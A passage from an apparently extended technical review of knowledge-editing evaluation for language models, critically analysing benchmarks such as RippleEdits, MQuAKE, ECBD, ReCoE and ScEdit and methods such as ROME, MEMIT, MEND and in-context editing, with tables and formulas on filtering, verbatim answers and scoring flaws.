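| GPT-NeoX, in-context | 37.5 | 92.4 | 40.1 | 74.4 | 100 | 100 | 74.1 |
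| LLaMA 7B, ROME | 22.0 | 37.4 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 100 | 100 | 49.4 |
| LLaMA 7B, in-context | 57.2 | 85.1 | 67.6 | 78.0 | 100 | 100 | 81.3 |
| GPT-3, in-context | 31.0 | 86.1 | 65.6 | 83.8 | 100 | 100 | 77.7 |

The paper summarises the weight-editing methods as averaging 38 to 66, but the averages in its tables range from 38.8 (MEND on GPT-2 XL, random subset) to 71.4 (ROME on GPT-NeoX, recent subset). The in-context baseline, which puts the fact in the prompt, beat weight editing on the same model in every case except that ROME result, where the baseline scored 69.9. Averaged over the three subsets, the baseline's lead over ROME was about 12 points on GPT-NeoX and 29 on LLaMA.

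The averages make the weight edits look better than they were. Aliasing scores never fell below 86.8 for any model, method or subset, and preservation scores were at or near 100 on the popular edits. Each counts for a sixth of the average. Without them, ROME's average on the popular subset with LLaMA drops from 49.4 to 24.1, while the in-context baseline's drops only from 81.3 to 72.0.

No method was best on every kind of question. On GPT-2 XL, averaged over the subsets, MEND scored higher than ROME on logical generalization (39.1 to 26.5) but lower on compositionality I (17.0 to 37.9). ROME did better on larger models, though most of the gain came between the two largest. Its average over the subsets was 50.6 on GPT-2 XL, 51.6 on GPT-J, 53.0 on LLaMA and 63.1 on GPT-NeoX.

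Cohen and colleagues then read 200 wrong answers for each of six combinations of model and method. They sorted the answers by whether the model had repeated the old answer, declined to answer (with "unknown" or "a mystery", for example), or given a different wrong answer.

| Model and method | Old answer | Declined | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-2 XL, in-context | 32% | 27% | 41% |
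| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX, in-context | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA 7B, ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, in-context | 11% | 71% | 18% |

In every row, therefore, at least 68% of the failures were something other than a repeat of the old answer. The paper describes these as erroneous changes to the model's knowledge. That fits the last column, but refusals are harder to interpret. If a prompt tells a model to imagine that Bill Gates married a woman it has little information about, "unknown" may be the most sensible answer to a question about the consequences. GPT-3 lost points for such answers. In a further sample of 100 logical generalization questions, it declined to answer 49% of the time, compared with 28% for LLaMA, which would help explain why GPT-3 scored so much lower on that type. The refusals do show that something changed, so a test that records only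 right and wrong answers misses part of an edit's effect.

### The filter

All of these scores come from a filtered version of the benchmark. It keeps an edit only if the edited model gives the new object when asked the direct question, and a test question only if the unedited model already had the knowledge that the question depends on. For instance, if an edit gives someone a new mother, the model must be able to name that woman's children before it is asked about the person's new siblings. Cohen and colleagues also describe this second condition as the model having answered the test question correctly before the edit. For a propagation question, that can only mean that it gave the old answer.

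After filtering, 29% of the questions in the recent subset remained for GPT-2 XL and 55% for GPT-3. In the popular subset, 71% and 94% remained. The paper does not report the in-context baseline's scores for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J because too few of its edits were testable (20% or less of each subset).

The filter complicates several of the comparisons above. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8 on logical generalization in the random subset and 5.5 in the popular one. For GPT-J, 34% of the random questions passed the filter, against 76% of the popular ones, so the random score comes from a more select group. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular entities are harder because more facts depend on them, which may be right. The filter also complicates the trend with model size, since larger models were tested on more of the questions.

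The effect is easiest to see when two methods differ greatly in how often their edits work. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, adapted MEMIT to models that write by filling in masked positions over several steps, instead of from left to right. The adapted method often failed when the new object was more than one token long. A correction, which optimises the edit on partly filled-in answers as well, made many more edits work. They then ran 100 popular edits under the original RippleEdits protocol, with two ordinary models for comparison:

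| Model and method | Edits that passed, out of 100 | Logical generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, MEMIT | 44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5, MEMIT | 99 | 0.06 |
| LLaDA (diffusion), adapted MEMIT | 18 | 0.33 |
| LLaDA, with the correction | 58 | 0.14 |
| Dream (diffusion), adapted MEMIT | 20 | 0.50 |
| Dream, with the correction | 70 | 0.22 |

Logical generalization scores are less than half as high with the correction on both diffusion models, but the corrected method was scored on many more edits, and generally harder ones. When Park and Jo looked only at edits that both versions had made successfully, both scored 0.33 on LLaDA and 0.50 on Dream. These comparisons rest on nine and eight edits, far too few to rule out a real difference, but they show that the gap in the table could come entirely from the filter. Park and Jo also warn against comparing the scores directly.

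Their results also make an odd pair with those of Dong and colleagues, who ran MEMIT on the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with edits from the same popular subset:

| Measure, in per cent | Park and Jo | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that worked | 44 | 99.8 |
| Logical generalization | 19 | 18.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 100 | 75.7 |
| Preservation | 100 | 31.2 |
| Relation specificity | 65 | 38.0 |

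The scores for logical generalization are nearly identical, but those in the other rows differ enough to have come from different methods. Even the share of successful edits differs, so the two groups must have either judged success differently or applied MEMIT differently. The filter is an obvious candidate for the high scores in the left column, though other details of the set-ups could also contribute. A RippleEdits score means little unless the reader knows how the test was run.

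### Whether to filter

The case for filtering is that an unfiltered score combines three failures: the edit failed, the model didn't know the other fact the question requires, or the model had both facts and didn't combine them. Only the third is a failure to propagate the edit. Liu and colleagues, who do not filter, concede that many RippleEdits questions are about obscure entities, so the model often doesn't know the second fact. Dong and colleagues argue that the original questions partly measure whether the model agrees with Wikidata.

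Liu and colleagues object that the filter gives every model a different set of questions, so they score all methods on the same set. Filtering on edit success also hides how often a method's edits work, which is what a user would most want to know. A method whose edits work 18% of the time can outscore one whose edits work 58% of the time, because the first method's average leaves out the harder edits.

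A filter can also remove questions for the wrong reason. *SUIT* (2025), a paper on a new editing method, reports an attempt to filter the older zsRE dataset by what Llama-3 knew before the edit. Only 144 of 19,086 items were left when the model also had to give the expected answers to the unrelated questions. Much of the loss was due to format, because the dataset's answers are bare names and the model tends to reply in full sentences. Its reply began with "the" 4,902 times. The researchers dropped the filter for zsRE and checked whether the model's answers to unrelated questions were the same before and after the edit.

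Some papers apply a condition on prior knowledge to only one side of the test. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, ran five weight-editing methods on GPT-J. Let $C_c$ be the facts that should change, $C_s$ the facts that should stay, and $K_s$ those facts in $C_s$ that the original model had right. With $f^+$ for the edited model, their two measures are

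$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\big|\{\,i \in C_c : f^+(s_i, r_i) = o_i^*\,\}\big|}{|C_c|}$$

$$\text{NRR} = \frac{\big|\{\,j \in K_s : f^+(s_j, r_j) \neq o_j\,\}\big|}{|C_s|}$$

PRR is the share of facts that changed as they should, and NRR is the share that the edit wrongly disturbed. On RippleEdits, the five methods averaged a PRR of 62.5% and an NRR of 64.7%. A fact counts as disturbed only if the model had it right before the edit. But NRR divides the count by all the facts in $C_s$, including those the model never knew, so under this definition the rate among known facts must be at least 64.7%. PRR has no condition on prior knowledge, so a low PRR could mean that the edits failed to propagate or that GPT-J lacked the other facts, and a high one could include answers that the unedited model already gave.

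Dong and colleagues offer three ways to deal with missing knowledge. The first removes questions whose intermediate fact the model can't supply. The second rebuilds the question around the model's answer for that fact, even if it is wrong. The third writes the intermediate fact into the question. This lets every model attempt every question, but it makes the task easier because the model no longer has to recall that fact.

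Much of the disagreement goes away if the filter's two conditions are treated separately. What a model knew before the edit doesn't depend on the editing method, so filtering on prior knowledge alone still gives every method the same questions for a given model. Edit success does vary by method, but a paper doesn't need to filter on it. It can report edit success separately and count failed edits in the main score. To measure how well successful edits propagate, it can also compare methods on the edits that all of them got right, as Park and Jo did, provided there are enough of those edits for a meaningful comparison. Comparing different models remains difficult because they don't know the same things.

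## Tests based on chains of facts, new entities and practical reasoning

RippleEdits questions are worded using templates and stay within two hops of the edited fact. Other tests use longer chains of facts, descriptions of new entities, comparisons and sums, and everyday "how to" questions. Some authors call success on such questions "portability", which is also Zhang and colleagues' name for their broader score.

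### Chains of two to four facts

*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced the most widely used test of this kind. According to a later audit, *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the dataset's builders took a part of Wikidata with 37 relations and the most common entities, followed paths of two, three or four facts through it, and had GPT-3.5 word each path as a question in three ways. For example, one question is about the capital of the country where the Indian actor Kamal Haasan is a citizen. If an edit makes him a US citizen, the answer should change from New Delhi to Washington.

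The counterfactual part has 9,218 cases, and most papers use a sample of 3,000, with 1,000 for each chain length. A separate part has 1,868 cases based on real changes, with one edit each. A counterfactual case can change one or more facts in its chain, and 1,065 of the 3,000 sampled cases change every fact. Those 1,065 cases test whether a model can combine several new facts. Unlike the question about the prime minister's birth year, they don't require the model to use any fact it knew before the edits.

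A case counts as correct if the model answers any of the three wordings correctly, which is lenient. If the model had an independent 20% chance of answering each wording correctly, it would pass 49% of cases, though real wordings are too similar for the effect to be that large. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) also reports the share of individual questions answered correctly.

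A model can also reach the right final answer through a wrong step. Suppose an edit made Haasan a citizen of Japan and the model was asked which continent his country is in. A model that still treated him as a citizen of India would answer "Asia" and pass. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore proposes hop-wise accuracy, which requires every intermediate answer to match the correct path. This measure works only if the model writes out its intermediate answers. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* instead tests the edited fact, the unedited fact and the two-hop question separately. It uses 240 questions in which the edit changes the first hop and 359 in which it changes the second.

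In the main result of *MQuAKE*, GPT-J correctly answered 43.4% of the multi-hop questions before editing but only 7.6% after ROME edited it. The 43.4% is measured against the old answers, so it shows the model could often chain facts it had learned in training.

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) attributes such failures to models' tendency to retrieve a fact from deeper layers than these methods edit when the question doesn't name the fact's subject. If so, edits should fail more often when the edited fact is the second hop, whose subject is the unnamed bridge entity. The RippleEdits scores for ROME that Zhong and colleagues list fit this prediction for popular edits but not for random ones, where ROME scored 35.5% with the edited fact first and 49.5% with it second. This comparison isn't a clean test, though, because a model can answer correctly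 by just repeating the edit's new object when the edited fact comes second.

### Errors in MQuAKE and their repair

Zhong and colleagues found five kinds of error in the dataset. The counts below are for the 3,000-case sample.

| Error | Example | Cases affected |
|---|---|---|
| The question leaves out a step | "What religion is Albert Mohler associated with?", where the chain concerns his employer's religion | 672 |
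| One edited case changes the answer to another | One case gives Helsinki a new official language, while another still needs it to be Finnish | 998 with all cases edited, none with one |
| An edited case changes the answer to an unedited one | Haasan becomes a US citizen, but a question about his country's continent still expects "Asia" | 2,013 with 100 cases edited |
| Two edits contradict each other | The maker of the Ford Mustang becomes both Nintendo and Fiat | 3 |
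| Duplicate cases | | 4 |

The audit's finding that up to 76% of the cases are faulty comes from clashes between edited and unedited cases in the set of real changes. As Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, the original tests scored only edited cases, so these clashes couldn't affect their results.

The other errors don't explain ROME's low score either. ROME inserts one fact at a time, so its 7.6% presumably comes from tests of one case at a time, which have no clashes. Missing steps would still affect the score, but even if ROME got all 672 cases with missing steps wrong, it would score only about 10% on the rest.

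To repair the dataset, Zhong and colleagues had a large Llama model rewrite the questions, and they removed duplicates and contradictions. To handle clashes between cases, they wrote software that hides the conflicting edits whenever a question is asked. This works only if the edits are kept in an external store, because nobody can temporarily hide a fact that is already in a model's weights. For methods that edit the weights, they selected 6,334 cases that don't clash.

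### Scores that depend on an external memory

Many of the newer methods tested on MQuAKE don't change the model's weights. MeLLo, which the original paper proposed, stores the edited facts as sentences outside the model. The model splits a question into steps and answers each one, while the system searches for a stored fact that should replace the answer. GWalk, from Zhong and colleagues, stores facts as triples and looks them up by subject and relation. Scores for these methods measure how well the system splits questions and finds facts, not whether an edit to the weights propagates.

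The typical mistakes also differ. When asked for the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, MeLLo retrieved a made-up fact about the head of CBS because the sentences were similar. Guo, Sun and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering* that mistakes also accumulate along the chain. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes only 66% of four-step chains.

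Zhong and colleagues ran both kinds of method on the 6,334 cases. The table gives accuracy over all cases, in per cent, first with 100 cases edited and then with all of them edited:

| Model | ROME (weights) | MEND (weights) | GWalk (external memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | under 1 → under 1 | 12.8 → 7.2 | 57.6 → 56.6 |
| Mistral-7B | under 1 → under 1 | 11.8 → 6.8 | 56.3 → 54.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | under 1 → under 1 | 13.0 → 7.4 | 67.0 → 74.2 |

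The ROME column is weak evidence about propagation, because editing 100 cases evidently ruined the model. More than 6,000 of the questions concern unedited cases, and the model failed nearly all of those as well. The older figure of 7.6% is better evidence about whether a single ROME edit propagates.

GWalk's scores on the repaired data also need some caution. On the 3,000-case sample, with every case edited and Llama 3.1 8B answering, hiding edits that clashed between cases raised its accuracy from 39.6% to 71.4%. If the gain came only from the 998 cases with clashes, about 95% of them would have had to switch from wrong to right, but GWalk gets only 71% right overall. Hiding edits may also make the task easier in other ways, such as by removing facts that the search could confuse.

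The same division appears in more recent work. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Li, Tian and colleagues) describes most existing approaches as retrieving edited facts hop by hop. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses MQuAKE to compare its method with five others, of which only ROME changes the weights. It also tests how well a system ignores bad search results by adding as many as two irrelevant facts for each fact a question needs. *CaKE* (2025) is more relevant to weight editing, since only one of the six methods it compares itself with, MeLLo, uses retrieval.

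### Descriptions of new entities

Editing with a triple changes one property of an entity, but new information often describes an entity the model has never encountered. In *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) edited models with a one-sentence definition of a new entity, then tested them on other sentences about it.

Two datasets test whether a model can apply a new fact in related sentences. ECBD (Entity Cloze By Date) has 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, each with a phrase missing. After a model learns that Brexit was the United Kingdom's withdrawal from the European Union, for example, it should give "free movement" a higher probability as the missing phrase in a sentence about Brexit and the end of something. Entity Inferences has 170 handwritten sentences with a choice of answers. If a model learns that *Dracula* is a horror series, it should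 complete "Dracula makes me feel" with "scared" rather than "athletic".

Onoe and colleagues scored ECBD by perplexity, which measures how unexpected the missing phrase is to the model. For a phrase $y$ of $n$ tokens in a sentence $x$,

$$\text{ppl}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. An edit succeeds if it lowers the perplexity, and it should not change the perplexity of sentences about other entities. Entity Inferences is scored by accuracy, the share of sentences in which the model assigns the highest probability to the right option.

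These results are for GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters. ECBD-Easy consists of 152 questions in which the missing phrase also appears verbatim in the definition.

| Method | Entity Inferences, accuracy (higher is better) | ECBD, perplexity (lower is better) | ECBD-Easy, perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 34.1% | 38.8 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 57.7% | 36.8 | 12.1 |
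| MEND | 41.8% | 48.6 | 12.6 |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0% | 22.5 | 3.2 |
| Another entity's definition in the prompt | 27.7% | 55.1 | 35.7 |

Fine-tuning cut perplexity by nine points when the definition contained the phrase, but by only two on ECBD, where it rarely did. The training mostly affected words that the model had just seen. More training raised perplexity on ECBD.

The gain on Entity Inferences looks better, but 92 of its 170 answers also appear in the definitions. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on sentences about similar entities from 34.1% to 18.3%. ROME raised the accuracy of GPT-2 XL from 32.9% to 54.3% with a smaller drop on similar entities. However, whole definitions don't fit the format ROME needs, and its perplexity on ECBD was over 100.

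Hua and colleagues, who developed a later benchmark, point out that the definition in ECBD doesn't determine the missing phrase. A reader who knew only that Brexit was a withdrawal from the European Union might just as well expect "the transition period". Among sentences whose answer wasn't in the definition, few became much easier to complete even when the definition was in the prompt. A high perplexity on ECBD therefore doesn't prove that an edit failed to propagate. Comparing fine-tuning with putting the definition in the prompt gives better evidence, because it shows that the definition was useful and that fine-tuning captured little of that benefit.

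### Comparing, sorting and counting

MQuAKE questions spell out the steps that connect the facts, but many real questions don't. *Propagation and Pitfalls* (Hua, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReCoE, a dataset of 5,037 questions of six types in which a model has to work out which facts it needs. For example, the Chicago Blackhawks have won six Stanley Cups and the Pittsburgh Penguins five. Swapping the two records changes the answer to which team has won more, although neither edit includes a comparison. For counting questions and sums, the edit changes a number instead.

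The researchers tested Tülu, a family of models based on Llama, with the edited facts in the prompt, after fine-tuning and after MEMIT. The scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter model when it reasoned step by step, in per cent:

| Type | Example | Prompt | Fine-tuning | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | What is the largest city in British Columbia? | 54.1 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Comparative | Which distilled spirit has an alcohol content of 35 or less? | 54.0 | 51.0 | 3.6 |
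| Counting | How many symphonies did Beethoven compose? | 34.6 | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Sorting | Sort Nanaimo, Victoria and Seattle by size | 14.3 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Aggregation | How many states and provinces do the US, Canada and Mexico have in total? | 20.9 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Subtraction | How many more provinces does Mexico have than Canada? | 10.0 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Average | | 31.3 | 14.0 | 2.8 |

The score is the share of answers that switch from the original answer to the counterfactual one. It appears to count only questions the model answered correctly before the edit, because Tülu answered 139 aggregation questions correctly and fine-tuning's exact score of 5.04% is 7 out of 139. Different models are therefore scored on different questions, as they are with the RippleEdits filter.

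Comparative questions account for much of fine-tuning's average, which would be 6.6% without them. The low scores with the prompt on sorting, aggregation and subtraction show that the reasoning itself was hard for this model. Larger models did better with the prompt, averaging 54.8% at 33 billion parameters, but fine-tuning stayed at 12.5%.

Hua and colleagues split success into two factors. With $Q$ for the question, $CF$ for the edited facts, $CA$ for the counterfactual answer and $P'$ for the edited model's probabilities,

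$$P'(CA \mid Q) = \underbrace{P'(CF \mid Q)}_{\text{recall}} \cdot \underbrace{P'(CA \mid Q, CF)}_{\text{coherent use}}$$

Suppose a model recalls the edited facts 20% of the time and reasons correctly from them 80% of the time, so it answers 16% of questions correctly. Perfect reasoning would raise this only to 20%, while 80% recall would raise it to 64%.

To measure the factors, the researchers had the language model Claude read Tülu's reasoning and judge whether the facts in it matched the edits and whether the final answer followed from them. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 87.4% of the reasoning was coherent before editing and 81.4% after fine-tuning, so recall was the main problem. Dividing the average score of 14.0% by 81.4% gives an implied recall of roughly 17%. The fine-tuned model still brought up relevant facts when it reasoned, but rarely in their edited form. Yet when the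 researchers tested the sentences in isolation, the model generally assigned higher probability to the edited ones than to the originals.

With MEMIT, recall was even lower than with fine-tuning, and coherence fell to 15.1%, so even perfect recall would have given a score of only about 15%. The edits damaged the model rather than merely failing to propagate. Hua and colleagues attribute the damage partly to the facts, many of which have complicated subjects or several valid objects and don't fit MEMIT's triples well. This is plausible, since MEMIT had done well on the simpler CounterFact edits.

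The formula also leaves out right answers that a model reaches without the edited facts. The full expression has a second term:

$$P'(CA \mid Q) = P'(CF \mid Q)\,P'(CA \mid Q, CF) + P'(\neg CF \mid Q)\,P'(CA \mid Q, \neg CF)$$

This term can be large. On comparative questions, the 13-billion-parameter model edited with MEMIT switched to the counterfactual answer about 137 times. But its reasoning was coherent in only 4.8% of the 1,171 cases, or at most 56. At least 81 of the successes must therefore have come from incoherent reasoning, and many were probably guesses.

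### Questions about how to do something

*SCEDIT* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an edit carries into practical instructions. For instance, if an edit makes Ford the manufacturer of the Porsche Panamera, the steps for booking a maintenance service should change. The benchmark has 1,830 counterfactual edits from CounterFact and 1,762 real changes, with about four questions for each.

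For one score, GPT-4o wrote instructions based on the old fact, and the researchers cut them off just before the old object. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the prompt contains a question about how a Chinese traveller can visit the tower, three steps of the answer, and the unfinished line "Step 4: Buy a flight ticket to". As in CounterFact's efficacy score, the edit passes if the model assigns a higher probability to "Rome" than to "Paris".

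A matching specificity score checks that "Paris" remains more likely in instructions for visiting the Louvre. The edited model also writes full instructions of its own, and GPT-4o rates from 1 to 7 how well they agree with the edit. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on the counterfactual edits:

| Method | Direct question | How-to question | How-to specificity | Agreement of full text with the edit |
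|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.3% | 9.2% | 92.5% | 2.48 |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 98.8% | 8.4% | 2.97 |
| ROME | 99.95% | 90.2% | 75.7% | 4.32 |
| MEMIT | 98.6% | 58.9% | 92.1% | 3.67 |
| Fact in the prompt | 92.3% | 77.0% | 56.5% | 4.35 |

The how-to score is a weak test of propagation, because the right answer is the new object itself and the prompt leads straight to it. It is closer to a paraphrase test in a longer context. Fine-tuning scored highest even though its full instructions were often useless; one only repeated the word "English". Across all the results, the how-to score correlated at only 0.17 with the rating of the full text.

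That rating is more informative, but it also depends heavily on which names appear. Instructions that mention only the old object get 1, those that mention both the old and new objects get 2, and those that mention neither get 3. MEMIT's 3.67 is therefore not much better than the score for mentioning neither. People also found the rating difficult, and agreement among three human raters was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

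Li and colleagues introduce the benchmark with an example that would make a better test. When Singapore stops requiring visas for Chinese visitors, correct travel instructions should leave out the visa application. A test would have to judge the whole plan, because comparing two names can't show whether a step is missing.

Li and colleagues also tried 100 of the edits on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5, but only by adding facts or worked examples to the prompt. Those results therefore measure reasoning from a prompt rather than propagation through the weights. The weight-editing scores above for MQuAKE, ECBD, ReCoE and ScEdit all come from models released in 2024 or earlier and may not describe how edits behave in current models.

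## Answers that can be copied and answers that must be worked out

A model can pass some propagation questions by repeating words from the injected fact. ScEdit's how-to score has this weakness, and fine-tuning on ECBD helped mainly when the missing phrase was already in the definition. Liu and colleagues measured how far the problem affects RippleEdits by separately scoring the questions whose answers a model could copy and those whose answers it has to get elsewhere.

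### Dividing the RippleEdits questions

Liu and colleagues count four of the six question types as efficacy questions: logical generalization, both kinds of compositionality, and subject aliasing. The other two, preservation and relation specificity, are specificity questions. They then split each group by comparing the accepted answers with the sentence that states the injected fact. If $\mathbf{f}$ is that sentence and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of accepted answers, a question is verbatim when

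$$\exists\, a \in \mathcal{A} : a \text{ is a substring of } \mathbf{f}$$

and non-verbatim otherwise. Their test set has 500 edits and 2,959 efficacy questions. The counts in the last two columns follow from the published rates, and their totals match the ones in the paper.

| Type | Questions | Verbatim rate | Verbatim | Non-verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 230 | 55.2% | 127 | 103 |
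| Compositionality I | 1,679 | 11.7% | 196 | 1,483 |
| Compositionality II | 273 | 100% | 273 | 0 |
| Subject aliasing | 777 | 100% | 777 | 0 |
| All efficacy questions | 2,959 | 46.4% | 1,373 | 1,586 |

The paper's overall verbatim rate is 31.9%, but that figure includes the specificity questions. Among the questions meant to show that an edit worked, nearly half have an answer that appears in the edit. This is unavoidable for aliasing and compositionality II, because the edit's new object is always an accepted answer.

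Aliasing makes up 57% of the verbatim group, while compositionality I makes up 94% of the non-verbatim group. Comparing the two groups' scores therefore mostly means comparing direct questions that use another name for the subject with two-hop questions that start from the edit. The two-hop questions are harder because the model can't copy the answer and also needs a second fact, which it may never have learned. A cleaner comparison would be between the 196 verbatim compositionality I questions and the 1,483 non-verbatim ones, but the paper doesn't report those scores.

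Some verbatim questions still require reasoning. The question about Nicholas Carminowe's siblings is verbatim because its answer, "Prince", appears in the injected fact. But the model has to reverse the fact to answer correctly, and a model that always repeats the new object would wrongly answer "Nicholas Carminowe".

A model can sometimes give a non-verbatim answer without reasoning. Suppose an edit changes someone's country to France, and a question asks for the official language of that person's country. "French" doesn't appear in "France", so the question is non-verbatim, but a model could answer correctly just because the edit made everything connected with France more probable.

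### What each method gained

Liu and colleagues used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Before editing it, they trained it on the question-answering dataset TriviaQA to give short answers and then stop. They applied each edit separately and let the model generate up to 20 tokens. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each response with the accepted answers.

"Continued training" in the tables below means four gradient steps on the sentence that states the fact. The paper tested two versions each of MEMIT and MEND, and the tables show one of each. All scores are out of 100. The last column, which is not in the paper, weights the two groups by their number of questions.

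| Method | Verbatim | Non-verbatim | All efficacy questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 11.6 | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| In-context baseline | 36.7 | 22.4 | 29.0 |
| Continued training, all layers | 76.0 | 7.8 | 39.4 |
| Continued training, three layers | 41.8 | 9.7 | 24.6 |
| MEMIT | 22.5 | 12.7 | 17.2 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 | 34.3 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 | 47.1 |

Continued training on all layers raised the verbatim score by 64 points and lowered the non-verbatim score slightly. MEND showed the same pattern. On non-verbatim questions, MEMIT gained 3.5 points and PropMEND, the paper's proposed method, gained 13.2, the only substantial gain among the weight edits here. But PropMEND's training questions came from the same benchmark, so part of its gain may come from learning what kind of answer each question requires.

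The scores by question type show where the gains came from:

| Method | Logical gen. | Comp. I | Comp. II | Aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 13.5 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| In-context baseline | 31.9 | 24.9 | 22.6 | 39.2 |
| Continued training, all layers | 11.4 | 10.4 | 89.3 | 93.0 |
| MEMIT | 13.3 | 14.8 | 13.9 | 24.9 |
| MEND | 11.7 | 10.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| PropMEND | 25.0 | 27.7 | 85.7 | 82.1 |

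Continued training improved the model's scores only on the two question types that accept the new object as an answer. The other two types include 323 verbatim questions, on which the model's average score, by subtraction, was about 22 before training and 24 after. So even when the answer appeared in the injected sentence, the model did much better only if that answer was the new object.

Reasoning is unlikely to explain the 89.3 on compositionality II. To name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, the model must know that Prince founded the label. RippleEdits contains many obscure entities, and a model of this size is unlikely to know the linking fact nine times out of ten. With the edit in the prompt, the same model scored only 22.6. The trained model probably gives the new object whenever a question mentions the edit's relation, which is the editing overfit that Zhang and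 colleagues described. PropMEND's 85.7 may have the same cause, so its non-verbatim score is better evidence that it helps edits propagate.

MEMIT may score low on these two types because it ties the new object to the subject's name. An aliasing question uses a different name, and a compositionality II question only describes the subject, so the edit may have little effect on either. Whether a model copies an available answer depends on the editing method as well as the question.

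The in-context baseline is weaker here than in the original RippleEdits results. It scored only 39.2 on aliasing, even though the prompt contained the answer. Cohen and colleagues reported 100% for larger models, but they had removed the edits that failed on the direct question. The baseline's score of 22.4 on non-verbatim questions, which PropMEND matched, therefore shows what this small model could do with the fact in its prompt. A stronger model would probably do better.

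### How pooling reverses a ranking

On non-verbatim questions, the in-context baseline beats continued training by 22.4 to 7.8. Pooling the two groups puts continued training ahead:

$$\text{Continued training} = \frac{1373 \times 76.0 + 1586 \times 7.8}{2959} \approx 39.4$$

$$\text{In-context baseline} = \frac{1373 \times 36.7 + 1586 \times 22.4}{2959} \approx 29.0$$

Continued training on the sentence made the model much better at stating the fact but no better at answering most of the questions that build on it. A reader who saw only the two numbers above would wrongly conclude that training made the fact more usable than putting it in the prompt did.

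Which method scores higher depends on the mix of questions. With these scores, continued training beats the in-context baseline on any test in which more than about 27% of the efficacy questions are verbatim. A benchmark's designers could change the winner just by adding or removing aliases. Weighting the four types equally, as the original RippleEdits average does with its six, widens the gap further, with continued training at 51 and the in-context baseline at about 30.

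When Pohl and colleagues scored all six types together, the unedited model scored higher than all four editing methods they tested. They applied 16 edits at a time to GPT-J and checked whether an accepted answer appeared in the generated text. The unedited model scored 54.3%. The best editing method, a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA, scored 53.7%, and MEMIT scored 47.5%. The unedited model also came first on GPT-2 XL.

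A model that has learned nothing new can get the best score in this comparison because, as Pohl and colleagues note, it answers the specificity questions correctly by design. Those questions test whether the model's other answers stayed the same. It can also gain credit on efficacy questions that accept an old answer. A single average over RippleEdits therefore can't show that an edit propagated.

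### Accepting any answer on the list

RippleEdits also accepts some answers that were right before the edit, such as "singer" for the professions of Prince's siblings. That question is non-verbatim, so removing answers that a model could copy still leaves some that it already had.

The unedited model's score gives a rough idea of how much old answers matter, since none of its right answers can come from the edit. When Liu and colleagues graded by exact match instead of with GPT-4o-mini, the unedited model got 4.0% of the non-verbatim efficacy questions right, including any lucky guesses. Old answers therefore can't have inflated scores on these questions by much. The effect could be larger in a bigger model, which is more likely to know what Tyka Nelson did for a living.

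Subtracting the unedited baseline only partly solves the problem, because an edit can destroy some old answers while adding new ones, and the two changes partly cancel out. It would be better to accept only answers that became correct because of the edit. In the example, that leaves "member of parliament".

### Exact match and a model judge

The exact-match score in the same study has a more basic flaw. It searches the combined text of the question and the model's response for an accepted answer, so the model passes any question that already contains one, regardless of its response.

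Liu and colleagues noticed this on preservation questions, where the unedited model scored 51.1% by exact match but 10.4% when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. They checked examples and found accepted answers inside the questions. This is probably because the original "which are not" wording of this question type includes the name Nicholas Carminowe, which the later answer list accepts.

The published figures suggest that the flaw also affects efficacy questions. By exact match, the unedited model got about 218 (13.0%) of the compositionality I questions right, but only about 63 non-verbatim efficacy questions of any type. So at least 150 of the 196 verbatim compositionality I questions must have been marked correct before any edit. A model this small is unlikely to have known that many answers, since it got just 4% of the non-verbatim questions right. Most of these questions probably contain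 their own answer. For instance, the answer may be the edit's subject, which appears in both the fact and the question.

A model judge avoids this problem but has others. GPT-4o-mini is instructed to mark each answer from 0 to 10, with 3 for an answer of "minor relevance" and 5 for one that is moderately relevant but inaccurate. The paper says that a response counts as correct if it matches any accepted answer, which suggests right-or-wrong scoring, but the scores look more like averages of the marks. The in-context baseline scores 31.9 on the 230 logical generalization questions, whereas 73 right answers would give 31.7% and 74 would give 32.2%. The exact-match figures for these questions all correspond to whole numbers of right answers.

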